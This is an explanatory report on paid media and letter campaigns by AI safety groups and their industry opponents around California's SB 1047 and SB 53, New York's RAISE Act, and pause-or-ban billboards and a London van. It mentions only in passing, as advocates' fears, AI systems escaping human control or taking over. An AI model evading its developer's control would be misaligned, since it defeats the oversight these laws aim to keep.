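# Paid media campaigns by AI safety advocacy groups since 2023

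## Who buys advertising about AI safety, and what they want

Since 2023, nonprofits in the United States and Britain concerned about advanced AI have bought billboards, newspaper pages, television spots, online ads and sponsored videos, and have organised public letters. They fear that AI systems may soon help someone build a biological weapon, or escape human control and do great harm on their own. Some want laws requiring AI developers to take more care. Others want governments to stop the most ambitious work altogether, and at least one group has campaigned for both.

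AI safety advertising comes from groups whose main concern is the safety of advanced AI, and from a few allies who have joined them on particular bills. AI companies also advertise, but to sell products. Paid media means space, airtime or promotion that a group pays for, as opposed to news coverage it gets for free. The distinction is not always clear. A group may rent one cheap billboard mainly in the hope that a reporter will photograph it, and an open letter is free to sign, but somebody pays the staff who collect the signatures.

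Advertisers count their purchases in impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, whether or not the person notices it. The price of a thousand impressions is called the CPM (M is the Roman numeral for 1,000). At a CPM of $20, a group with $1 million can buy 50 million impressions, which might reach five million people ten times each.

US law distinguishes ads largely by what they ask people to do. An issue ad argues for a policy, for example by urging people to "tell the governor to sign the bill," without asking them to vote for or against a candidate. Express advocacy openly asks people to elect or defeat a named candidate. An organization's legal form determines which kind of ad it may pay for. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the ordinary charitable kind, may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby freely and do some election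 work. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Because of these rules, American advocacy groups commonly pair a charity with a separate "action" body that does the lobbying.

### The buyers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has campaigned in more of these forms than most groups. It was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff across the US and Europe, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). FLI also claims there to be the world's oldest AI think tank, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley dates from 2000. MIRI worked for most of its history on the theory of how to make very powerful AI safe. It turned to the public when its leaders concluded that the theory would not be ready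 in time, and it now argues for an international halt.

ControlAI operates in the UK as a private company limited by guarantee, a common structure for British nonprofits, and in the US as a 501(c)(4), according to its *About Us* page. It drafts bills, lobbies politicians, runs ads and makes videos. The Campaign for AI Safety, a much smaller group that started in 2023, also called for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

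Other safety groups concentrate on American legislation and elections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The Alliance for Secure AI, which launched in 2025, tries to make the American public, including conservatives, aware of the risks of advanced AI. Public First Action backs candidates who favour AI regulation and has taken money from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

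All of these are primarily AI safety groups. Encode is a less clear case because young activists founded it to fight harms from algorithms already in use, and it took up frontier AI later. It has since sponsored both of California's big AI safety bills. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps write a bill and get it passed.) Economic Security California Action is an ally rather than a safety group, and its interest is in who gains from the technology. In its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), its director, Teri Olle, gave more room to a planned public computing cluster than to the safety rules in the same bill.

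### Rules for frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because computation is easier to measure than capability, lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The California and New York bills that safety groups have run ads supporting share a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, but they differ a good deal in what they require of developers who cross it.

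The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training a model, to protect it against theft and tampering, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Its central provision would have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a human did it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalty for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat could have reached $10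 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a group of experts to develop a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law that Newsom signed, followed that group's work. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The developer must also issue a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models used only in-house.

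SB 53 omits the release ban. A developer does not violate it by releasing a model it has found dangerous, so long as it reports honestly and follows its own framework. The law penalizes companies that make false statements or depart from what they published. Whether to ban such releases depends largely on how one interprets limited evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for proof may leave no time to act if capabilities advance suddenly.

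New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) started out stricter than California's SB 53 and moved towards it. The governor first signed the act in December 2025 and signed the negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Most of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's almost word for word. New York adds an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers must register with that office, name their principal owners and pay its costs.

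| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Any whose model takes over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, or who substantially retrain such a model | Those with a model over 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As SB 53, for models with a link to New York |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
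| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life |
| Largest penalty on a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

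Federal law could override all this state legislation through preemption, which stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Under its own text, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Much of the groups' later advertising is therefore meant to protect state laws and is aimed at federal policymakers.

Congress has considered limiting state AI laws several times, but none of these efforts had become a statute by the start of December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act,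 which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all subjects that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

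The industry says differing state AI laws are costly and confusing, and wants federal law to preempt them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, told a panel that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to a temporary freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

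### A pause or a ban

Groups such as ControlAI and MIRI consider these laws inadequate because none of them forbids building a more powerful model. They are concerned about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (some groups write ASI, for artificial superintelligence). ControlAI defines it more strictly, as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

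Supporters of a ban argue that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers. Such a system might kill everyone, and since there would be no second attempt, they want governments to prevent its development until someone can show that it is safe. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls outright prevention the common-sense response and compares the danger with that of nuclear weapons, where luck as well as statecraft has so far averted disaster. The argument depends mostly on the premise about control. People who expect control methods to improve along with the models will see published frameworks and incident reports as a sensible start, but others will see them as paperwork that does not prevent a catastrophe.

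A pause is milder because developers stop only for a fixed time, or until they meet some condition, and then carry on. The same group can make both kinds of demand. FLI, for example, campaigns for state and federal safety rules and has also organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. Even SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, so the people who wrote it shared at least some of the fears of those who want a pause or a ban.

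The demands differ in who can grant them. A governor can sign SB 53 by a known date, and everyone can see whether he did. A ban on superintelligence would need national governments to act, and probably an agreement between several of them, so an advertiser has no single person to address and no deadline for judging the result.

### How an ad is supposed to move policy

An ad changes no law by itself. Somebody has to see it and then do something, and campaigns differ in who that somebody is.

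Some ads are meant to put direct pressure on a decision-maker. The audience may be one governor, his staff and the people whose opinion he cares about, so the advertiser can buy a few ads in well-chosen places, such as a newspaper he reads or a screen near his office. The ad can work without persuading him that the bill is good if it convinces him that voters or donors are watching and that a veto would hurt him politically. The number of impressions matters little for this kind of campaign. It is hard to tell whether the ad influenced him, because a governor hears from lobbyists, colleagues and companies in the same weeks and rarely explains which of them changed his mind.

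Other ads try to change what voters think, in the hope that politicians will follow. This takes far more money and more steps. People have to notice the ad, remember it, and either change their view or care more about the one they already hold. Politicians then have to notice the shift and fear it. FLI's reasoning relies mainly on making people care more. Hardin asserts that regulating AI already has broad support in both parties outside Washington and the Bay Area, and presents the campaign as a way to show that policymakers are at odds with their own voters. If that is right, whether people vote on the issue is a better test of the ads than a poll showing majority support for AI rules, since most people supported them beforehand.

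The remaining approach is to recruit people who then act. Such an ad carries a call to action, such as a request to email a lawmaker, and the advertiser can track the action rate, which is the share of people asked who do it. If a group asks 200,000 people to write to their representative and 1,000 do so, the action rate is 0.5%. Even that rate could be useful, because a legislator who seldom hears about AI may well notice a few dozen letters from constituents. ControlAI reports that people have used its online tools to send 50,000 messages to lawmakers, and that its content has drawn more than 150 million views. These two figures don't give an action rate, because one person can account for several views, many of the videos may not have asked viewers to do anything, and one supporter can write to several lawmakers.

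## Ads urging a governor to sign an AI safety bill

A bill normally needs the votes of at least 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members to pass the California Legislature. After that, its supporters need to persuade only the governor. SB 1047 reached this stage at the end of August 2024, when the Senate passed it 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the office of Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill. Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it, and he could not change the text.

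Urging a governor to sign a bill suits advertisers with little money, who can fit the whole request on a banner, show it near the Capitol and stop paying on a known day. But opponents also have only one person to persuade, and those who already know the governor can call him instead of buying an ad. Advertisers also can't easily tell whether the governor is still open to persuasion. On 17 September 2024, Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws* (Meyer, 2024) reported the next morning that he had not yet made up his mind about SB 1047.

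### The campaign for SB 1047

Three organizations had sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. Other groups joined them once the bill reached Newsom, and began by sending letters. On 3 September the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, sent him one with Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and two other nonprofits. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), the letter answered claims that it was too early to regulate AI and that the bill would hurt startups. It called the bill "remarkably light-touch", a phrase from an earlier letter by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

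The first ad with a known date came on Monday 9 September. An airplane circled the Capitol and the nearby I-80 freeway from 4 to 7 pm, towing a banner that read "GOV NEWSOM: SIGN SB 1047 INTO LAW TODAY". Economic Security California Action's *SB 1047 Takes Flight!* (2024) gives these details but no price. Commuters could not have learned from the banner that the bill concerned AI, but the group probably cared more about reaching the governor's staff and reporters. In its release, the group offered the press a photograph of the flight and an interview with its director, Teri Olle, who said Newsom could "cement his legacy" by signing the bill.

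On the same day, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The letter had more force than most of the others because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, so some signatories were contradicting their current or former employers about technology they had worked on. Former OpenAI staff had already published a reply to that company's opposition, and Future of Life Institute's *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* recommended the reply to its 43,000 newsletter subscribers.

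The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also produced a full-page ad addressed to Newsom. It opened with praise for California's "groundbreaking AI" and ended with "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today." The ad did not explain what the bill did. It was written for a reader who already knew, and who might worry that signing would make him look hostile to the state's most famous industry. FLI's copy carries no newspaper's name, date or price, and there is no known record of where the ad ran. The wording dates it to the weeks when the bill awaited a signature, but it may never have run. FLI's newsletter after the veto, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, referred to a call to action from the week before and linked to two videos about the bill's support, but did not mention a newspaper ad.

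The evidence on television ads has a similar gap. American broadcasters post their orders for political and issue ads in a public file. The FCC's *Political Files* (2024) show that a Washington television station posted an order from FLI on 12 September 2024 and an invoice on 2 December. The dates fit the SB 1047 campaign, but the list of files doesn't give the ad's subject or price. FLI may well have been advertising about something else, since a Washington station would be an odd choice for reaching a governor in Sacramento.

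About two weeks before the deadline, the sponsors posted an appeal on the campaign's website, *Help spread the word!*, asking online creators to record themselves calling on Newsom to sign, post the videos and tell other influencers about the campaign. The videos needed to be only thirty seconds long, and the sponsors offered talking points, draft scripts and comments on finished videos. The appeal mentioned no fee, so the videos probably cost the campaign nothing beyond staff time. They could show Newsom that people with their own audiences cared about the bill, though he might have noticed if several followed the same script.

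Parents and actors sent the last large groups of letters. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a family advocacy organization, wrote to Newsom on 17 September, addressing him "as a parent yourself". It compared AI with social media, where families had been left to deal with the harm afterwards. A Change.org petition, *Governor Newsom*, made the same comparison. The comparison let supporters explain an unfamiliar danger through one voters already knew, although the harms of social media are very different from those that SB 1047 defined as critical.

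The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had pushed for two laws on digital replicas of performers, and Newsom had just signed both at its headquarters, so he could have supposed that Hollywood had got what it wanted. The letter's signatories thanked him for the two laws but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", as The Verge reported in late September. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, argued in a passage reprinted on the blog Astral Codex Ten that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them even dismissed it, and that they would support anything that hurt AI. The blog's author, who favoured the bill, agreed that the union's first letter read that way, but he found more specific concern about existential risk in the later one.

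On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The release lists more than 70 academics, 120 employees of frontier AI companies, 100 youth leaders and 180 artists as supporters. It says over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition run by Accountable Tech. It also claims the support of 77% of California voters, though the two sides disputed how pollsters had worded the question. The release doesn't mention television or digital ads, and it is unclear whether the sponsors bought any. The plane is the only purchase by a sponsor with a firm date and place.

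### The opposition and the veto

Opponents of SB 1047 also relied on letters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on 22 August, before the final votes, calling the bill premature and duplicative of federal work. Six days later, eight organizations, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Bay Area Council, asked him to veto it. Chamber of Progress, a trade group with funding from Google, Apple and Amazon, published their letter in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). When the Assembly passed the bill that week, one of the group's directors complained in its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* of laws based on "science fiction fantasies".

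Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that opponents mainly objected to the testing and safety requirements, which they said would endanger startups and open-source AI (models that anyone can download and alter). They said little about the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

By then the legislature had already made significant concessions to the industry. In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed a planned state agency, stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, and dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but most of the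 other large opponents continued to oppose it.

No known ad by an opponent names SB 1047. The closest is a Facebook campaign by the American Edge Project, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta. Between February and June 2024, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 ads against AI regulation, which between 6 and 7.5 million people saw, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. That is about $25 per thousand people. But the ads did not name the legislation they opposed, and the complaint in their template letter was about laws "in Washington". The ads may have made some Californians warier of AI rules in general.

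The industry could have afforded a large media campaign against SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) reported that two associations with money from Google spent $9.7 million in the third quarter of 2024 on media against other California bills. Opponents of SB 1047 seem to have preferred private lobbying and influential allies. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill publicly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against it. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. The blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, who had reason to blame their defeat on money, and it does not establish what Conway said to Newsom or whether it influenced him.

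Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before the deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

He argued first that a threshold based on cost and computation would cover the wrong models. Smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used. It would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities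 were heading and could change with the technology.

Wiener replied that these criticisms contradicted each other, since Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised them while legislators could still amend the text. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone had opposed the bill because it did not cover small models. That may be true of the politics, but it does not show that small models are safe. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone building a weapon than a very large chatbot.

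Newsom's second objection is perhaps the more important, because it would apply to any law like SB 1047. One of the blog's sources read it as a preference for regulating how models are used. Under that approach, if a law firm adapts a general model to do paralegal work, the firm should bear most of the responsibility. This is sensible for paralegal work but much less so for terrorism, since a terrorist who adapts a model will not comply with California's rules about its use. The law can then reach only the original developer, which was the main reason for regulating large models.

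The supporters' ads had not addressed any of this. Supporters used the plane and the full-page ad to tell Newsom to sign, and FLI assured him that he could protect innovation by doing so. Only some of the letters offered arguments about whether the threshold was badly designed.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley would help lead the state's work on AI guardrails, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). Supporters of the bill were suspicious of Li, who had written an article against it and founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that led much of the public opposition.

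### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which, unlike SB 1047, he could present as the governor's own policy. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published while the bill awaited a decision, described it as enacting the recommendations of the experts Newsom had convened. This was a stronger argument than any SB 1047's supporters could have put on an aerial banner, because Newsom would have had to reject his own advisers' approach to veto SB 53.

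Business groups advertised in California that summer, though mostly about AI regulation in general or about other bills. In August the California Chamber of Commerce launched its "Keep California Leading the AI Race" campaign, with digital ads and videos online and in public places. It was planned to run for several weeks as lawmakers finished their work for the year. CalChamber (2025) did not name a bill or give a budget. It urged officials to avoid "uneven, only-in-California regulations" and warned that too many hurdles might drive companies and their tax payments to other states. By its figures, one part of the AI sector employed about 111,000 Californians in 2023 and brought in about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

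CalChamber also pointed out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom had cited the same number in his veto message as a reason to regulate carefully, and SB 1047's sponsors had cited it that day to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world. The figure can be used to argue for or against regulation because it shows that California's rules matter a great deal.

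The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition set up by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, bought ads that are easier to trace. For *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) searched Meta's public library of political ads and found that the network had spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics in three months. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children AI companions that were foreseeably capable of harmful conduct. Dozens more opposed another bill by the same Assembly member, and several criticized AI "red tape" or urged legislators to "stand with Little Tech". None of the ads he describes named SB 53.

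TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, spent about $10,000 on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064. It also advertised against AB 1018, a bill on discrimination in automated decisions, as it announced in *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California’s Economy*. The $10,000 is small compared with the nearly $200,000 TechNet reported spending on lobbying in the first half of 2025, which covered these and many other bills. By contrast, the American Innovators Network spent more on ads in three months than the $40,000 it reported spending on lobbying in that half-year.

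The industry's attention to other bills may have helped SB 53. Bills on companion chatbots and automated decisions affect many businesses, while SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a few very large developers. A startup that adapts someone else's model therefore had much less reason to pay for ads against SB 53.

There is little evidence that supporters of SB 53 paid for ads. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Economic Security California Action credited a "multi-year campaign of advocacy" by Wiener, itself, Encode and the Secure AI Project, but did not mention advertising. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2025), called the law vital and a sign of growing demand for safeguards. Neither statement shows whether supporters paid for ads on SB 53. The opponents' Facebook ads are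 publicly established, but the amount spent on any supporters' ads, their placement and their wording are not.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. According to the forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a New York governor formally has ten days to sign a bill, but a tacit understanding with the legislature extends this. Unlike Newsom, Hochul could also negotiate changes, known as chapter amendments, as a condition of signing, so campaigners had to ask for more than a signature. In early December a prediction market gave the act an 80% chance of becoming law, but a badly weakened act would also have counted.

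The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, had opposed the bill from the start and expressed "deep concern" in a letter to legislative leaders two days before the vote (AI Alliance, 2025). On 23 November it began running ads on Meta's platforms under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". The ads claimed that the act would slow an industry responsible for 400,000 high-tech jobs in the state. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) estimated from Meta's ad library that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. That would be at most $12.50 per thousand people reached, about half what the American Edge Project had paid the year before.

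Meta, New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon are members of the AI Alliance. Field asked several member universities whether they knew they were part of an ad campaign against an AI safety bill, and none answered before she published.

The ads dealt with jobs, but the AI Alliance's main objection was more technical. On its campaign page, the group argued that the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" was unworkable for open-source developers, who can't see who is using a model or withdraw it once they have published it. The bill would also have required them to report some safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large one, if they cost more than $5 million in computation, so a developer would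 also have to consider the risks of models distilled from its own.

This is a fair objection to duties that begin after release, since nobody can monitor a million private copies. It is less persuasive against the release ban, because a developer can test a model before publishing it, and being unable to recall a dangerous model is a reason to test more carefully. The AI Alliance also argued, much as Newsom had about SB 1047, that a spending threshold ignores what a model can do.

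Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid for election ads against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had sponsored the act. The ads put pressure on future sponsors of such bills as well as on Bores.

A search found no paid ads supporting the RAISE Act, though small online purchases are easy to miss. Supporters used their own mailing lists and gathered signatures from others. In the late summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies* asked New Yorkers among its 44,000 subscribers to message Governor Hochul through an online form. It said that 84% of New Yorkers supported the act and that the industry was "likely spending millions" to stop it. The only opposing ads with a published estimate cost a small fraction of that, but FLI was writing before those ads began and may have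 been counting lobbying.

More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul on 12 December, asking her to sign the act "as passed by the New York State Legislature". Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, organised the letter with ParentsTogether. An online petition, The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, supplied a message with the subject line "Don't Water Down the RAISE Act". Both appeals opposed weakening the act before it was signed, since a weakened version might achieve little. The act dealt with biological weapons, automated crime and other large-scale disasters, and had little to do with the harms the parents described.

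Hochul wanted to replace the whole bill with the wording of California's SB 53. Legislators won back a few provisions that went further than the California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but the release ban was removed and the maximum penalties were cut to a tenth. The Tech Oversight Project was still urging Hochul not to water the act down on 15 December, but on 20 December, after she had signed the weaker version, it congratulated the act's authors on a "key victory".

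## Billboards, vans and cinema spots for a pause or a ban

Groups that want a pause or a ban have no single governor to address, and most of the politicians who would have to agree have never considered the idea. Some of these groups have turned to outdoor advertising, partly because a politician who drives past a billboard knows that voters and reporters see it too. A billboard near a parliament or an AI company's office also stays up for weeks, while an online ad appears briefly on one person's screen.

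A billboard buyer can choose the location but not who passes it. Drivers have a few seconds to read the billboard, which is enough for a slogan and perhaps a web address, but not for an argument. People can't click on a billboard, and billboard companies estimate impressions from traffic.

A safety group can advertise on San Francisco's streets to reach people who build frontier models, but it has to compete with dozens of other strange signs about AI. AI startups have covered the city with slogans such as "Agents don't work without evals", according to Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026). Louise Mozingo, an urban design professor at Berkeley who has studied the technology industry, told the reporter that she had no idea what the startups were advertising. This probably doesn't bother them, since their customers are the few people who do understand. Gazetteer SF's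 *So funny we forgot to laugh* argues that the advertisers mainly want to provoke the press and social media and to impress investors.

In the autumn of 2025, somebody rented a two-sided billboard above a bar at Market and 16th Streets in San Francisco in the name of a made-up company, Replacement.AI. It read, "Our AI does your daughter's homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her," and added that this was totally legal. The company's website offered to get rid of humans and advertised an addictive chatbot for children. More of its billboards appeared in Times Square. Landymore reports in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* that a picture of the San Francisco board went viral after an influencer, Matt Bernstein, posted it, but that many people who saw it on Reddit missed the joke. Their mistake was understandable, since a real startup had recently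 told the city to "Stop Hiring Humans".

The website was a parody, but it offered a pre-filled form for writing to one's representatives about unsafe AI development. To reach the form, people had to see the billboard or the photograph, look up the company, realise that it was a parody and keep reading. Those who took the ad for a real one may have come away angrier at AI companies, but they would not have found the form. The campaign has not published how many letters people sent. Gazetteer SF could not find out who had paid for the campaign, so it may not have been the work of an AI safety group.

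### Small billboards in San Francisco and London

The Campaign for AI Safety was one of the first groups to use billboards to argue for halting AI, and it had hardly any money. In a 2023 newsletter, its founder, Nik Samoylov, announced a new set of billboards, only in San Francisco for the time being, and asked for donations to reach more people in more cities. A supporter, Dee Kathuria, contributed the wording and designs. The newsletter doesn't include the slogans, addresses or price.

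The price must have been small, because at one point that year the campaign's account held $2,073, less than it spent in a week. If outdoor space cost $10 per thousand impressions, the whole balance would have bought about 207,000 impressions, or roughly one for every four residents of San Francisco. Most advertisers would expect no effect until the same person had seen an ad several times.

The campaign ran surveys to compare billboard designs. It also learned from a trial radio ad in Cairns, Australia, that the ad had to mention AI in several places because some listeners tuned in halfway through. A billboard slogan about "scaling" or a "moratorium" would likewise mean little to someone glancing up at it if the letters "AI" were easy to miss.

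In October 2023 the group advertised in London before the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles north-west of the city. Less than two weeks before the summit, the group emailed supporters that it was running "a small-scale billboard campaign" in London (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). The campaign called for a pause on AI scaling, which means training more powerful models by using more computation and data. The same email asked for donations to fund the London ads.

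It is hard to find any effect of either set of billboards. In the October email, the group promoted a supporter's petition for a worldwide moratorium, which had 48 signatures. It also mentioned an exposé of the campaign by a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, and told readers that at least more people now knew about the group's work. That is a reasonable attitude for a group that could not afford much publicity, but Weiss-Blatt drew her material from the campaign's website, not its billboards.

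### ControlAI's van and the Bletchley summit

According to the same email, ControlAI was doing "bigger campaigning in London". ControlAI had formed that month to oppose responsible scaling policies, which it expected to be on the summit's agenda. Under these policies, an AI company promises to have certain safeguards in place before its models reach certain levels of capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, it is supposed to stop training or hold back the release until they are. Supporters saw this as a conditional pause. ControlAI thought the policies would let companies keep building more powerful models without any real limit, with a government's approval.

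It rented a truck with a video screen and sent it around Parliament Square. The screen showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. The caption described him as having "made ChatGPT possible" and as a government adviser. The video also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the bad outcome from advanced AI would be "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

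The route suggests that ControlAI wanted to reach members of Parliament, officials and political reporters, who might affect what Britain asked for as host. Few of the foreign delegates would have seen the truck. The slogan must have puzzled ordinary passers-by, because hardly anyone outside the field had heard of responsible scaling, but ControlAI didn't need them to understand it. Like the startups in San Francisco, it was using a public ad to reach a small audience. The truck's cost isn't public.

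The truck annoyed some people who shared ControlAI's fears. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, an employee of Christiano's research organization, who declared a conflict of interest, complained that the video seemed to attack Christiano. The employee objected even more that ControlAI's website did not identify who ran it. The employee argued that people trying to change policy should give their names so that others can debate them, especially if they attack individuals.

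Other readers disagreed, and some thought the video treated Christiano as a credible source, much as a news report would, and represented his views on the danger accurately. One defended anonymity in general because campaigners may have good reason to fear retaliation. A reader who liked the video still worried that people would assume the men on the screen agreed with the message on the back of the truck.

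A truck ad can fit someone's estimate of the danger from AI but not their opinion of what governments should do about it. ControlAI soon gave up its anonymity, and its website named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at the AI company Conjecture, as the campaign's director.

In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI claims that it kept the summit's communique from endorsing scaling or scaling policies. It also claims to have reversed an endorsement of them, to the point that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, would not use the term even when asked directly. The group takes credit for making AI front-page news and lists among its achievements a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk.

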